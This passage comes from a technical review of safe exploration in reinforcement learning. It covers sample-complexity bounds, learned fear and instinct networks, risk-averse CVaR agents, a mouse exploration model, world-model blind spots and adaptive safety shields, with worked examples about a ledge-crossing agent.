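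The car experiment shows that safe learning can work outside a simulation, but hitting a tyre was not fatal. The cost of a collision grew with the car's energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. Every trial ended with a reset. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems: learning in a single life without resets, and providing guarantees for particular states instead of average cost.

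### How many extra trials safety requires

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, study how much a safety limit slows an agent that explores without reward. The agent receives its task only after exploring, so it has to learn about the whole environment. It then has to find a nearly optimal policy for the task without collecting more data.

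Their method, SWEET, requires a known cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget by at least a known amount κ. At first, the agent follows only the baseline. Once its model is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline leaves room to spare, it considers other policies and keeps those for which

estimated cost + possible error of the model ≤ budget.

Among the policies known to be safe, the agent follows the one for which the possible error is largest, much as ActSafe does. With high probability, the agent stays within its expected-cost budget throughout exploration.

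For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best earlier methods without a safety limit needed a number of episodes that grows as HS²A/ε², where ε is the tolerance. If safety matters only during exploration, SWEET needs at most about

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Δ is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. Both bounds grow in the same way as ε shrinks, and this is the sense in which safety costs "nearly no additional" trials.

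The factor 1/Δ² can still be large. If death is the only harm counted, Δ can't be larger than the permitted chance of dying. Permitting a 10% chance per episode therefore multiplies the bound by at least 100, and permitting 1% multiplies it by at least 10,000. The baseline's spare room κ matters less when the goal is high accuracy. With κ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it adds only 4% to the bound. The bound is an upper limit, so an agent might need fewer trials in practice.

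Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for certain environments with too many states to list. There, κ also multiplies the main term, so a baseline close to the limit slows exploration at every level of accuracy. If the later task has its own safety limit, the bound for small environments grows by another factor that depends on how tight that limit can be.

The proof also depends on measuring safety as an average, which lets an agent follow the baseline in most episodes and a dangerous policy in a few. Suppose the budget is a 10% chance of death and the baseline carries a 5% chance. The agent could then follow a certainly fatal policy in about one episode in 19 and still meet its budget. SWEET can use such combinations to learn about policies that would be unsafe by themselves, which is how it gathers enough data for any later task.

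## Rare hazards: learned warnings, forgetting and the cost of proof

Every method for exploring within a safety limit relies on some estimate of the danger, and rare hazards are the hardest to estimate. Suppose that each crossing of the ledge carries a slip risk of only 0.1%, and that the agent crosses many times instead of once. An expected-cost budget of 1% per episode would permit ten crossings in every episode. Over 1,000 crossings, however, the agent falls with probability

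1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

### How many safe crossings prove a ledge safe

An agent that has crossed n times without falling cannot conclude that the risk is zero. It can only rule out risks that would have made such a record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the risk p at which an unbroken record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To lower the bound, the agent has to keep crossing, and it may die before it finishes:

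| Safe crossings needed | Upper bound on the risk | Chance of dying in the test if the true risk is 0.1% | Chance of dying if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

An agent needs about 3,000 safe crossings to show that the risk of death is below 0.1% per crossing. If the true risk is exactly 0.1%, the agent has a 95% chance of dying during that test. Even on a ledge ten times safer, about a quarter of agents die during the test. For the chance of death during the test to be less than 1%, the true risk per crossing must be below about 1 in 300,000, which is 300 times lower than the 0.1% threshold.

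A designer with many robots can divide the test among them. If 3,000 robots each cross a ledge once, with a 0.1% risk of being destroyed, the designer loses three on average and the rest can share the result. A single mortal agent can't do this, and its record of survival looks the same whether the ledge is safe or the agent has been lucky.

### Intrinsic fear

An agent needs less proof about each new ledge if it can recognise danger from what it has seen elsewhere. One approach is to train a predictor on past disasters and use its output as a warning. The warning can lower the agent's reward, block an action or give the agent more information.

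An early version came from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016). The paper studied deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-term reward of each action and learn from random batches of stored experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones become a tiny part of the training data. The network then forgets the danger, and the agent returns to it.

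Suppose an agent has ten falls in its first 10,000 steps and none in the next 10 million. If its memory holds only the latest million steps, it no longer contains any falls. If it keeps every step and draws 32 at random for each update, a batch contains a fall about once in 31,000 updates.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game they called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it falls off either end. The best policy is to climb until the edge is close and then step back. The network learned a good policy quickly, but after further training it moved the player right from every position, and the player started falling again.

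Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a separate network F that estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. After each disaster, the agent stores the last k states before it in a danger memory, which it never empties. Other states go into a safe memory. F trains on equal numbers of examples from the two memories, with a target of 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The agent then learns the value of its actions from

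reward + value of the best next action − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the strength of the fear.

On the hill, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear network stopped dying within 14 runs. In the cart-and-pole balancing game, a warning of about five steps sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the researchers used k = 20. They also trained an ordinary network more often on its past disasters, but this did not help. The agent apparently needed a penalty for approaching a disaster as well as a memory of it.

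The results on Atari games varied more. Each lost life counted as a disaster. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary agents. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed, while the one with intrinsic fear learned to cross.

#### What fear costs a curious agent

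Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the agent loses at most λε in average reward per step. With λ = 40, the limit is useful only if ε is below 2.5%, since an agent cannot lose more than 1 per step.

That condition suits a driving task better than curiosity-driven exploration, because a novelty reward can make the danger zone one of the most rewarding places to visit.

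Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples also exaggerates rare risks. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes of about 100 steps, crosses the ledge once in each and falls once. With k = 5, the ledge makes up one-fifth of the danger memory and about 1% of the safe memory. An ideal predictor trained on the two memories equally would give the ledge a danger score of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%,

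although the agent fell on only 0.1% of its crossings. The exaggeration makes a rare danger easy to learn about, but it could also keep a curious agent out of the far room permanently. A designer can't read such a score as a probability of death.

### Training where accidents are harmless

A fear network needs examples of disaster before it can predict one. If each crossing carries a 0.1% risk of a fall, 37% of agents don't fall in their first 1,000 crossings, and collecting ten examples takes 10,000 crossings on average. A mortal agent can't collect ten, because its first fall kills it. Several researchers have therefore trained the network in settings where accidents do no damage.

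Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, took their idea from animal instincts, which spare an animal from having to learn about common dangers by experience. They trained a policy to reach a goal in a simulation without hazards. They then added hazard zones, kept the policy fixed, and trained a second network, the "instinct", to intervene when the policy was about to enter one. The agent's movement was

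m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action,

where the instinct chose m between 0 and 1. The instinct earned more reward by keeping m close to 1 while the policy made progress, and lost reward heavily for a collision. It therefore learned to take over only near hazards.

The researchers moved the trained instinct to two new tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box, where it protected a policy that started with random behaviour. Agents with the instinct collided far less often than agents without it, including those whose policy had already been trained among hazards. On the button task, the protected agents moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward. They still had a median of 608 collisions per training run, or about one for every 106 episodes of 1,000 steps. That rate is low only if the robot can survive entering a hazard zone.

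*A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) used a simpler predictor. An agent first practised in a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle. The researchers labelled a state dangerous if the agent's path from it led to a collision within two steps. They then trained a classifier to recognise dangerous states from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. The classifier was right 92% of the time.

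The agent then learned new tasks in 15 × 15 grids. Whenever the classifier detected danger, a hand-written rule took over and made the agent wait or move out of the obstacle's path. Over 2,000 episodes of training with each of two standard learning algorithms, the share of episodes that ended in a collision was:

| Task | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with warnings | SARSA alone | SARSA with warnings |
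|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The warnings also helped the agents reach the goal more often, because a collision ended the episode. But even the lowest rate, 0.9%, meant about 18 collisions per run. Entezami and colleagues point out that false detections are unavoidable and that many real tasks have no harmless practice area that behaves like the real environment.

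An accuracy of 92% would also mean much less if danger were rare. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier detects 92% of dangerous states but wrongly flags 8% of safe ones, only about 1% of its alarms are correct. An agent that heeds every alarm has to give up 8% of the safe states, and it still gets no warning in 8% of the dangerous ones.

#### Learning fear from examples

A designer can also show the agent examples of danger. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, compare this to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. Their agent must walk along a simulated pavement to a goal, and the episode ends without a penalty if it steps into the street. Before training, the researchers gave a memory network 38 short sequences that approached the street and 38 that did not. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever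 its last three observations resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

| Method | Average episode length (limit 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear at a similarity of 0.25 or more | 129 |
| Fear at a similarity of 0.60 or more | 135 |
| Fear at a similarity of 0.95 or more | 108 |
| Fear learned from single images | 61 |

At the two lower thresholds, the agent survived longer than one without fear, so a few examples provided some protection. At the strictest threshold, it died slightly sooner. The agent that had learned from single images received a small penalty all the time, which made it worthwhile to end the episode early.

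None of these agents averaged a task reward above 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method that started from a known good policy. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the low rewards partly to the learning algorithm's weak exploration. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to avoid a fatal place without first dying there, but only because someone else knew about the danger and could produce examples of it.

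### Warnings that leave room to explore

A warning that lowers rewards can make an agent too cautious, as the penalties for entering the water did in the island task. Without a distance reading, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes a way to give the agent a learned warning without penalising or blocking anything. A "steps-to-cost" network estimates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state in one step, two steps and so on, up to a fixed horizon. It is trained on the agent's own episodes. For instance, if the agent reaches an unsafe state at step 50, the state at step 47 is labelled 3. The network's estimates are added to the agent's observations, and the agent learns how to use them.

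The researchers added the network to CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained tasks. A simulated hand learning to turn a pen dropped it an average of 4,797 times during training, compared with 6,667 without the network, and its final score rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving simulation, the total penalty for collisions fell from 2,715 to 1,997, and the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, although it varied widely between runs. Better information therefore improved both safety and performance, but training the network still took thousands of failures.

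With a fixed horizon, the network can also miss some dangers. At the start of a long one-way track that leads to a hazard, the agent can no longer avoid the hazard, but the network classes the state as safe because the hazard is beyond the horizon. The viable set would exclude such a state. For some algorithms, the researchers also discarded experience from much older policies to keep the data relevant, so a network trained this way could eventually lose its examples of a danger that the agent had learned to avoid.

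Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, addressed a safety critic that blocked too many actions. The critic, which rated how safe each action was, came from related tasks that other agents had already learned. It rejected any action that scored below the average for its state. Since some action nearly always scores below average, it blocked actions even in the middle of an empty floor. In grids where the agent had to cross strips of lava, it stayed near the starting point and never earned a reward.

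Doan and colleagues added a check on the state itself. A neural network converts each image of the grid into 50 numbers, arranged so that safe and unsafe states lie far apart. The agent keeps a memory of up to 100 unsafe states it has visited and compares its current state with ten of them chosen at random. It consults the critic only if the average distance to those ten is small.

With the extra check, the agent explored the whole grid and could reach the goal. It entered the lava much less often than agents without a safety mechanism, but more often than the agent that stayed near the start. The method had some advantage in the test because the critic had already trained on two of the three lava layouts. Each result is also an average over only three runs.

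### Why agents underestimate danger

An agent with a warning system can still underestimate the expected harm. If 100 agents each plan to cross 500 times, with a true risk of falling of 0.1% per crossing, about 61 will never fall and will estimate the risk at zero. The others will estimate it at 0.2% or more. If agents can fall repeatedly, the average estimate is correct, but most agents underestimate the risk. If falls are fatal, every survivor underestimates it because none has ever fallen.

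In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) identify another cause, which applies even when the errors in an agent's estimates average out to zero. To reduce harm, an agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, but that estimate is often too low. Suppose four actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lowest of the four is 8 with probability 15/16, so it averages 8.25. The agent then uses this lowest estimate to evaluate earlier actions, which spreads the error to them. Scarce data worsen the problem by making the estimates noisier.

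Gao and colleagues compared two constrained algorithms' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes. Both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost during training.

Their remedy, MICE, adds an intrinsic cost near places where the agent has recently come to harm. The agent stores unsafe states in a memory, finds the ten that most resemble its current state, and computes

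intrinsic cost = √( sum of similarities ), where similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

A stored state identical to the current one has a similarity of 1. Similarity falls to about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.001 at a distance of 1, so the extra cost matters only near known hazards. A weight β controls the size of this extra cost. The algorithm raises β when the cost estimate is below the cost measured along recent paths and lowers it when the estimate is above.

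The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six training runs of 10 million steps for each task. MICE broke the safety limits far less than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were close to the true values.

Where the agent adds extra caution matters as well as how much it adds. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed safety margin of 3, 5 or 15, performance fell, and a margin of 5 led to more violations than one of 3.

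These results concern common harms. The navigation tasks allowed an average cost of 25 per episode, so the agent had plenty of unsafe states to remember. If each crossing carries a 0.1% chance of a fall, about 90% of samples of 100 crossings contain no fall. The measured cost would then usually be zero, and the correction would lower β while the agent still needed the warning. The memory also holds unsafe states only from the most recent round of training. Where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, as in driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

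### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Even an accurate estimate of a small risk may not deter an agent that maximises its average reward. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives rare harm more weight by averaging over only the worst outcomes. A setting α determines what fraction of outcomes to include. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0.

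In the ledge example, with a single crossing and a slip risk p smaller than α, the worst share α of outcomes consists of all the falls and some safe crossings. The value of crossing is therefore

CVaR = 20(1 − p/α),

and the agent crosses when this exceeds 5, which means p < 0.75α. At α = 10%, it accepts a risk of up to 7.5%, compared with 75% for an ordinary agent. At α = 1%, it accepts up to 0.75%. To refuse a 0.1% risk, it needs an α below about 0.13%. A designer who wants protection from rare harm therefore has to know roughly how rare it is.

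The result also depends on whether the measure applies to one crossing or to the agent's whole life. If the agent plans 1,000 crossings, each with a 0.1% risk, and earns something each time, the worst 10% of possible lives are those that end within about the first 105 crossings. Applying the measure to whole lives therefore gives the 0.1% risk a large effect even at α = 10%. If the agent instead applies the measure afresh at every step, α = 10% makes it plan as if each crossing carried a 1% risk.

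*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies the measure to an agent that plans with its beliefs about several possible environments, and shows that the agent becomes averse to both epistemic uncertainty (about which environment it is in) and aleatoric uncertainty (from chance). Suppose a ledge is equally likely to have no slip risk or a 2% slip risk. The chance of falling on the first crossing is 1%, so at α = 1% the crossing is worth 0 and the agent stays in the safe room, even though the danger may not exist.

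### How mice approach an unfamiliar object

Mice are more careful than typical artificial agents. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared the two in the same navigation task and found that, over 1,000 simulated trips, a standard agent never paused and took about 7 steps on average, while the mice took 14. An agent modified to be more sensitive to risk also took about 14.

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models this kind of caution using recordings of 26 mice that had found a new object in a familiar arena. There was no predator, but all the mice began by approaching cautiously, with the nose towards the object and the tail behind. Twelve "brave" mice later approached with the tail exposed, spending a lot of time near the object at first and then visiting less. Five "intermediate" mice also became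 confident, but their visits did not decline. Nine "timid" mice never changed their cautious approach.

The first of the model's three parts is an exploration bonus. Each simulated mouse starts with a pool of curiosity about the object, which shrinks while the mouse investigates and refills slowly while it is away. A confident approach uses up the pool faster, so it gives a larger bonus per step, but it also makes death more likely if a predator appears.

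The second part is a prior on danger, meaning what the mouse believes before it has any evidence. If θ is the chance of a predator noticing the mouse at a given step, the chance that one has done so by step t is

h(t) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θₜ).

The first step counts as safe. A long visit includes all the steps of a short one, so surviving short visits makes longer ones look safer too.

How quickly a mouse changes its mind depends on how firmly it holds its prior. Suppose two mice both expect a 28% chance of detection on a short visit. One holds this belief as firmly as if it were based on two earlier visits, and the other as if it were based on 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse expects a risk of about 5% and the second still expects about 25%.

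The third part is CVaR, which the simulated mouse applies at every step. A mouse with a low α gives more weight to the possibility that a predator will catch it.

In the fitted model, timid mice had a low α and firm priors in which danger rose steeply with the length of the visit. They made only short visits, so they gathered no direct evidence about longer ones, and their curiosity ran out before their fear did. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. The ledge agent becomes more reckless as the safe room loses its novelty, but these mice become less inclined to explore because the dangerous place loses its novelty. The model predicts that even timid mice would eventually become confident, but this could take a very long time.

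A separate group of nine mice met a familiar object in an arena where they had not seen it before. Their fitted priors showed less danger and less uncertainty, and the mice were also less curious about the object. Eight of the nine behaved like brave mice. Familiarity apparently reduced both their fear of the object and their reason to investigate it.

The data could not separate a pessimistic prior from an aversion to bad outcomes. The model fitted a timid mouse equally well by assuming that it expected more danger or that it expected less but cared more about the worst case. The model could reproduce the full range of behaviour with α = 1 for every mouse if the priors differed, but not if all the mice had the same prior and only α differed. It also fits some details poorly, such as visits that become shorter over time.

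### When the worst outcome is missing from the data

CVaR can only give more weight to dangers the agent already knows about. It multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α, so an outcome with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero. If an agent estimates CVaR from 500 safe crossings, the worst 1% are five safe crossings worth 20 units each, and the estimate is 20. Lowering α doesn't help, because the single worst crossing was also worth 20.

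A prior can supply the missing outcome. If the agent starts by treating every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 500 safe crossings it still estimates the risk of a fall at 1/502, or about 0.2%. At α = 1%, crossing is worth about 16 units and the agent crosses. At α = 0.25%, crossing is worth about 4 units and the agent stays in the safe room. The measure now makes the agent more cautious, but only because the prior gave some probability to a fall that the agent had never seen.

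If neither the data nor the prior represents a hazard, no choice of α will protect the agent from it. A simulated mouse whose prior ruled out predators would approach the object confidently even at the lowest α. The timid mice in the model stayed cautious because their priors included a predator, although the arena never contained one.

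## Hazards missing from the cost, the sensors or the model

An agent's protections can fail even against a common hazard. The agent may predict the harm correctly but have no cost for it, its sensors may give the same reading in a deadly place as in a safe one, or its model may wrongly predict no harm. A curious agent is especially likely to run into such hazards because it looks for situations its designer didn't plan for.

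### Three ways to miss a hazard

A hazard can be missing from the cost function. Suppose a robot explores a room with a vase on a low shelf, and its cost function lists only lava. The robot's camera shows the vase, and its model correctly predicts that bumping the shelf will break the vase. The predicted cost of the bump is still zero, so a harm budget never stops the robot, and the unfamiliar sight of the pieces earns it a novelty reward.

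A hazard can also be missing from the sensors. Suppose one grey floor tile in ten carries a deadly electric current, but all grey tiles look the same to the robot's camera. The robot's best estimate of the risk is then 10% for every grey tile. With a risk limit of 1%, it has to avoid them all, although 90% are safe. If it ignores the risk and crosses ten grey tiles, it has about a 65% chance of dying. More pictures would not help, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric to the robot, but a voltage meter would remove it.

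A hazard is missing from the model if the model's assumptions rule it out. A model in which every floorboard always behaves the same way cannot represent a board that breaks on the tenth crossing, and nine safe crossings only make the agent more confident. The environment can also change after the agent has learned about it. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps on a dry floor without slipping, then a pipe leaks and it begins to slip on 10% of its steps. After 100 steps on the wet floor, it has slipped about ten times without harm. If it gives all its data equal weight, it estimates the risk at 10/1,100, or 0.9%, so a shield with a 1% threshold would still let it walk along the edge of the lava.

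### How each protection fails

| Protection | Harm has no cost | Sensors cannot show the hazard | Model cannot predict the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment or MOP | Avoids death, but not harm that leaves the agent's options intact | Values deadly and safe cells equally | Values the deadly cell like any other |
| Shield | Permits the action | Blocks both cells or neither | Permits the action |
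| Return guarantee | Permits damage that leaves the way home open | Assigns both cells the same chance of return | Overestimates the chance of return |
| Pessimistic safe set | Finds a worst-case cost of zero | Accepts both cells or rejects both | Fails if no plausible model includes the hazard |
| Learned warning | Has no labelled examples to learn from | Gives the same warning in both cells | May give no warning |

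Empowerment and MOP protect an agent only from losses that its model predicts. In the earlier example with four actions, an MOP agent with γ = 0.9 took the fatal action about once in 59,000 steps. If its model wrongly predicts that this action leads to another ordinary cell, all four actions look equally good, so the agent takes the fatal one a quarter of the time, and raising γ no longer reduces that rate.

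Pessimism, as in ActSafe by As and colleagues, has a similar limit. If breaking a vase has no cost, its worst-case cost is zero under every plausible model. If the model predicts the wrong outcome, the margins of error help only if they are wide enough to include the actual one. ActSafe's camera version penalizes disagreement among neural networks, so if they agree on a wrong prediction, the penalty is zero and increasing its weight has no effect.

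### Models that agree and are wrong

In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found this problem in the type of compressed world model that Dreamer uses. They trained such models on four simulated movement tasks and measured uncertainty by the disagreement between five extra networks. They then had the models predict up to 50 steps ahead from familiar or unfamiliar states.

Imagined trajectories that started from unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar situations. Disagreement among the five networks then fell again, even as the predictions moved further from what would really happen. By contrast, when a model worked directly with positions and speeds, its predictions became unstable but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gave a warning. The Dreamer-type models could also predict too much reward when the familiar situations were rewarding.

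Berger and colleagues call the drift an observation, not a definitive finding, because they found it by inspecting plots of selected runs. They did not test ActSafe, but its camera version uses the same type of model and could have the same weakness.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model of a simulated car that was trained without examples of the car entering a certain danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car "teleported" to a safe place in the prediction. A safety check that relied on this prediction would have allowed the car to enter.

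### When the observations do not reveal the danger

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies missing sensor information with a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax rose above 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it prevented overheating in every trial.

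In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can show a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake only once.

A designer can look for such gaps in advance by measuring how much an observation reduces uncertainty about safety:

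share of uncertainty removed = I(observation; safety) / H(safety).

In the wax task, the estimated share was 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one. On accuracy alone, the ordinary camera looked much better than its 22% suggests. A classifier using its images was right 87% of the time, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. The test requires examples already labelled as safe or unsafe, so it cannot uncover a hazard nobody has thought of.

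Kim and colleagues also used the additional sensor only during training, to help the model learn visual signs of danger. This made the robot safer with an ordinary camera, but also more cautious. This training would not help with the electrified tiles, which give no visible sign of danger.

A model can lose information about a visible hazard when it compresses its observations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a maze in which a ball must avoid a block that appears only in the camera images. With two of the three representations tested, almost every safe action fell into the same group as a dangerous one, so a filter could not allow one and refuse the other. A representation designed for safety retained the block. In one comparison, a filter using that representation refused about half as many safe actions as the other filters.

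### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A model that cannot predict a hazard may still be uncertain about the area around it. A designer can therefore block any move whose epistemic uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε, even if there is no known hazard there.

This rule opposes curiosity. If the agent's intrinsic reward is u, the rule blocks the moves with the highest reward and caps the reward for any permitted move at ε. In the ledge example, the agent would stay in the safe room even if the far room lay across a solid bridge it had never used. The agent can still explore gradually if moves just below the threshold reduce its uncertainty about the moves beyond them. But an abrupt change, such as a door into an entirely unfamiliar room, could stop it permanently.

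Seo and colleagues measured both the protection and its cost. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. A safety filter replaced its action when the model predicted a failure that it could no longer avoid. In the full version, called UNISafe, the filter also treated very uncertain predictions as failures. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

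| What the filter treats as dangerous | Failed | Did not finish | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Unfamiliar situations, after training only on successes | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% |

Making the filter avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures cut the failure rate by 10 percentage points, but the success rate rose by only 4. Most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts. The filter also replaced about 38% of actions instead of 7%. The cruder uncertainty measure did not separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness, so the filter also blocked moves that were merely noisy.

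The robot had a task, so unfinished attempts serve as a proxy for lost exploration. A curious agent would probably lose more exploration, because it seeks out the uncertain moves that the filter blocks.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a simpler test, the model learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the danger zones. With a calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by the same amount, the filter recognised 96% of unsafe states but only 85% of safe ones. The calibration's statistical guarantee limits how often the method flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many hazards it misses.

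The rule also misses hazards that look familiar. A robot that has safely crossed many grey tiles has no reason to be uncertain about an electrified one that looks the same. The model's predictions can also hide a hazard. Seo and colleagues' filter recognised just 56% of unsafe states when it judged only how unusual the predicted state was and ignored the action that led to it, because the model tended to predict familiar outcomes even for unfamiliar actions.

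Seo and colleagues suggest using the same uncertainty as an intrinsic reward, so that an agent gathers data where its model is weakest. This reward would draw the agent toward the places that the uncertainty otherwise leads it to avoid, so the agent would need another way to judge which unfamiliar places are safe.

### Safety after the dynamics change

An agent can correctly identify harmful outcomes and still cause them if its actions no longer have the effects it learned. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight constrained algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals, using a single patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tested the trained algorithms on patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

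Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose in a healthy range 83% to 89% of the time. With new patients, this fell to 74% to 78%, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points for each algorithm. The eighth algorithm achieved less than 40% with either group. Satisfying a safety limit during training therefore did not ensure that an algorithm would satisfy it for a new patient.

A predictive shield recovered part of the loss. It forecast the effects of possible actions with a learned model that adapts to each patient's recent readings. The dangerous lower limit was 70 mg/dL, but the shield discouraged actions predicted to take glucose below 80, leaving a margin of 10 mg/dL for forecast errors. If the model overestimates glucose by more than this margin at most 5% of the time, an action that passes the check has at least a 95% probability of keeping glucose above 70 over the forecast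 period.

Among patients with type 2 diabetes who used an insulin pump, the shield raised time in the healthy glucose range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms, to 93% and 95%. It helped less when the original policy was poor, because it could only choose among actions the policy was likely to propose. For patients without a pump, it made glucose levels more variable with three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could also invalidate the forecasts.

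A similar shield for robots estimates physical properties that the agent cannot observe. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied the gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping in simulated navigation tasks. They drew the values from 0.3 to 1.7 during training and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests, which also had more obstacles.

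The shield uses the agent's recent movements to update its estimate of how the agent moves, and widens its safety margin when its predictions have been poor. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, it balanced reward and safety well in the new conditions. The most cautious comparison algorithm also had few safety violations but earned less reward.

The shield's margin was meant to fail on at most 2% of steps. At a 2% rate, if each failure were fatal and independent of the others, an agent would have an 87% chance of dying within 100 steps. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" if the practice data poorly cover extreme conditions.

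*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that predict what a robot will see. The method estimates the model's error during operation and checks safety against the worst outcome within that error. This improved safety in simulations and on hardware. However, an agent can measure an error only after seeing what actually happened, so the safety margin widens too late if the first serious error is fatal.

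ActSafe's theorem does not cover a change in dynamics either, because margins calibrated in one environment may not include the behaviour of another. Its results with altered motors and floor damping are therefore only experimental.

### Supplying a missing cost

If a harm has no cost, a better model of the environment will not make the agent avoid it, so someone has to point it out. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a safety filter that lets a user do this while the robot is running, by giving the filter an image of the situation to avoid. During training, images from the model's own data serve as the possible hazards. A user could provide a picture of a broken vase, but would have to think of the danger first, and the model would have to distinguish a broken vase from an intact one.

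An agent can also learn costs from experience. Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend their guarantees to this case by using

cautious cost = predicted cost + β × uncertainty about the cost.

Here β sets the size of the safety margin. The method protects the agent while it is unsure about a cost, but only if something measures the harm. If nothing records broken vases as harmful, the agent treats each one it breaks as more evidence that breaking vases has zero cost, and it becomes less cautious.

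### Preferring actions that the agent can undo

A designer who cannot list every harm can tell the agent to avoid changes it cannot reverse. This rule protects the vase even if the designer never listed it, because the robot cannot put the pieces back together. It also rules out any fall into lava that the model predicts.

The rule does not prevent harm that is easy to reverse, such as switching off a neighbour's heating for a night. It also fails for the electrified tile and the worn floorboard, because the model predicts that the robot can step back. The rule forbids some harmless experiments, such as cutting open a sealed box to see what is inside. Taken literally, it would forbid almost everything, because every movement uses energy and wears out the motors, so the designer has to decide which changes count.

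A softer version subtracts a penalty for losing access to states:

penalty = β × (share of states that the agent could have reached by doing nothing but can no longer reach).

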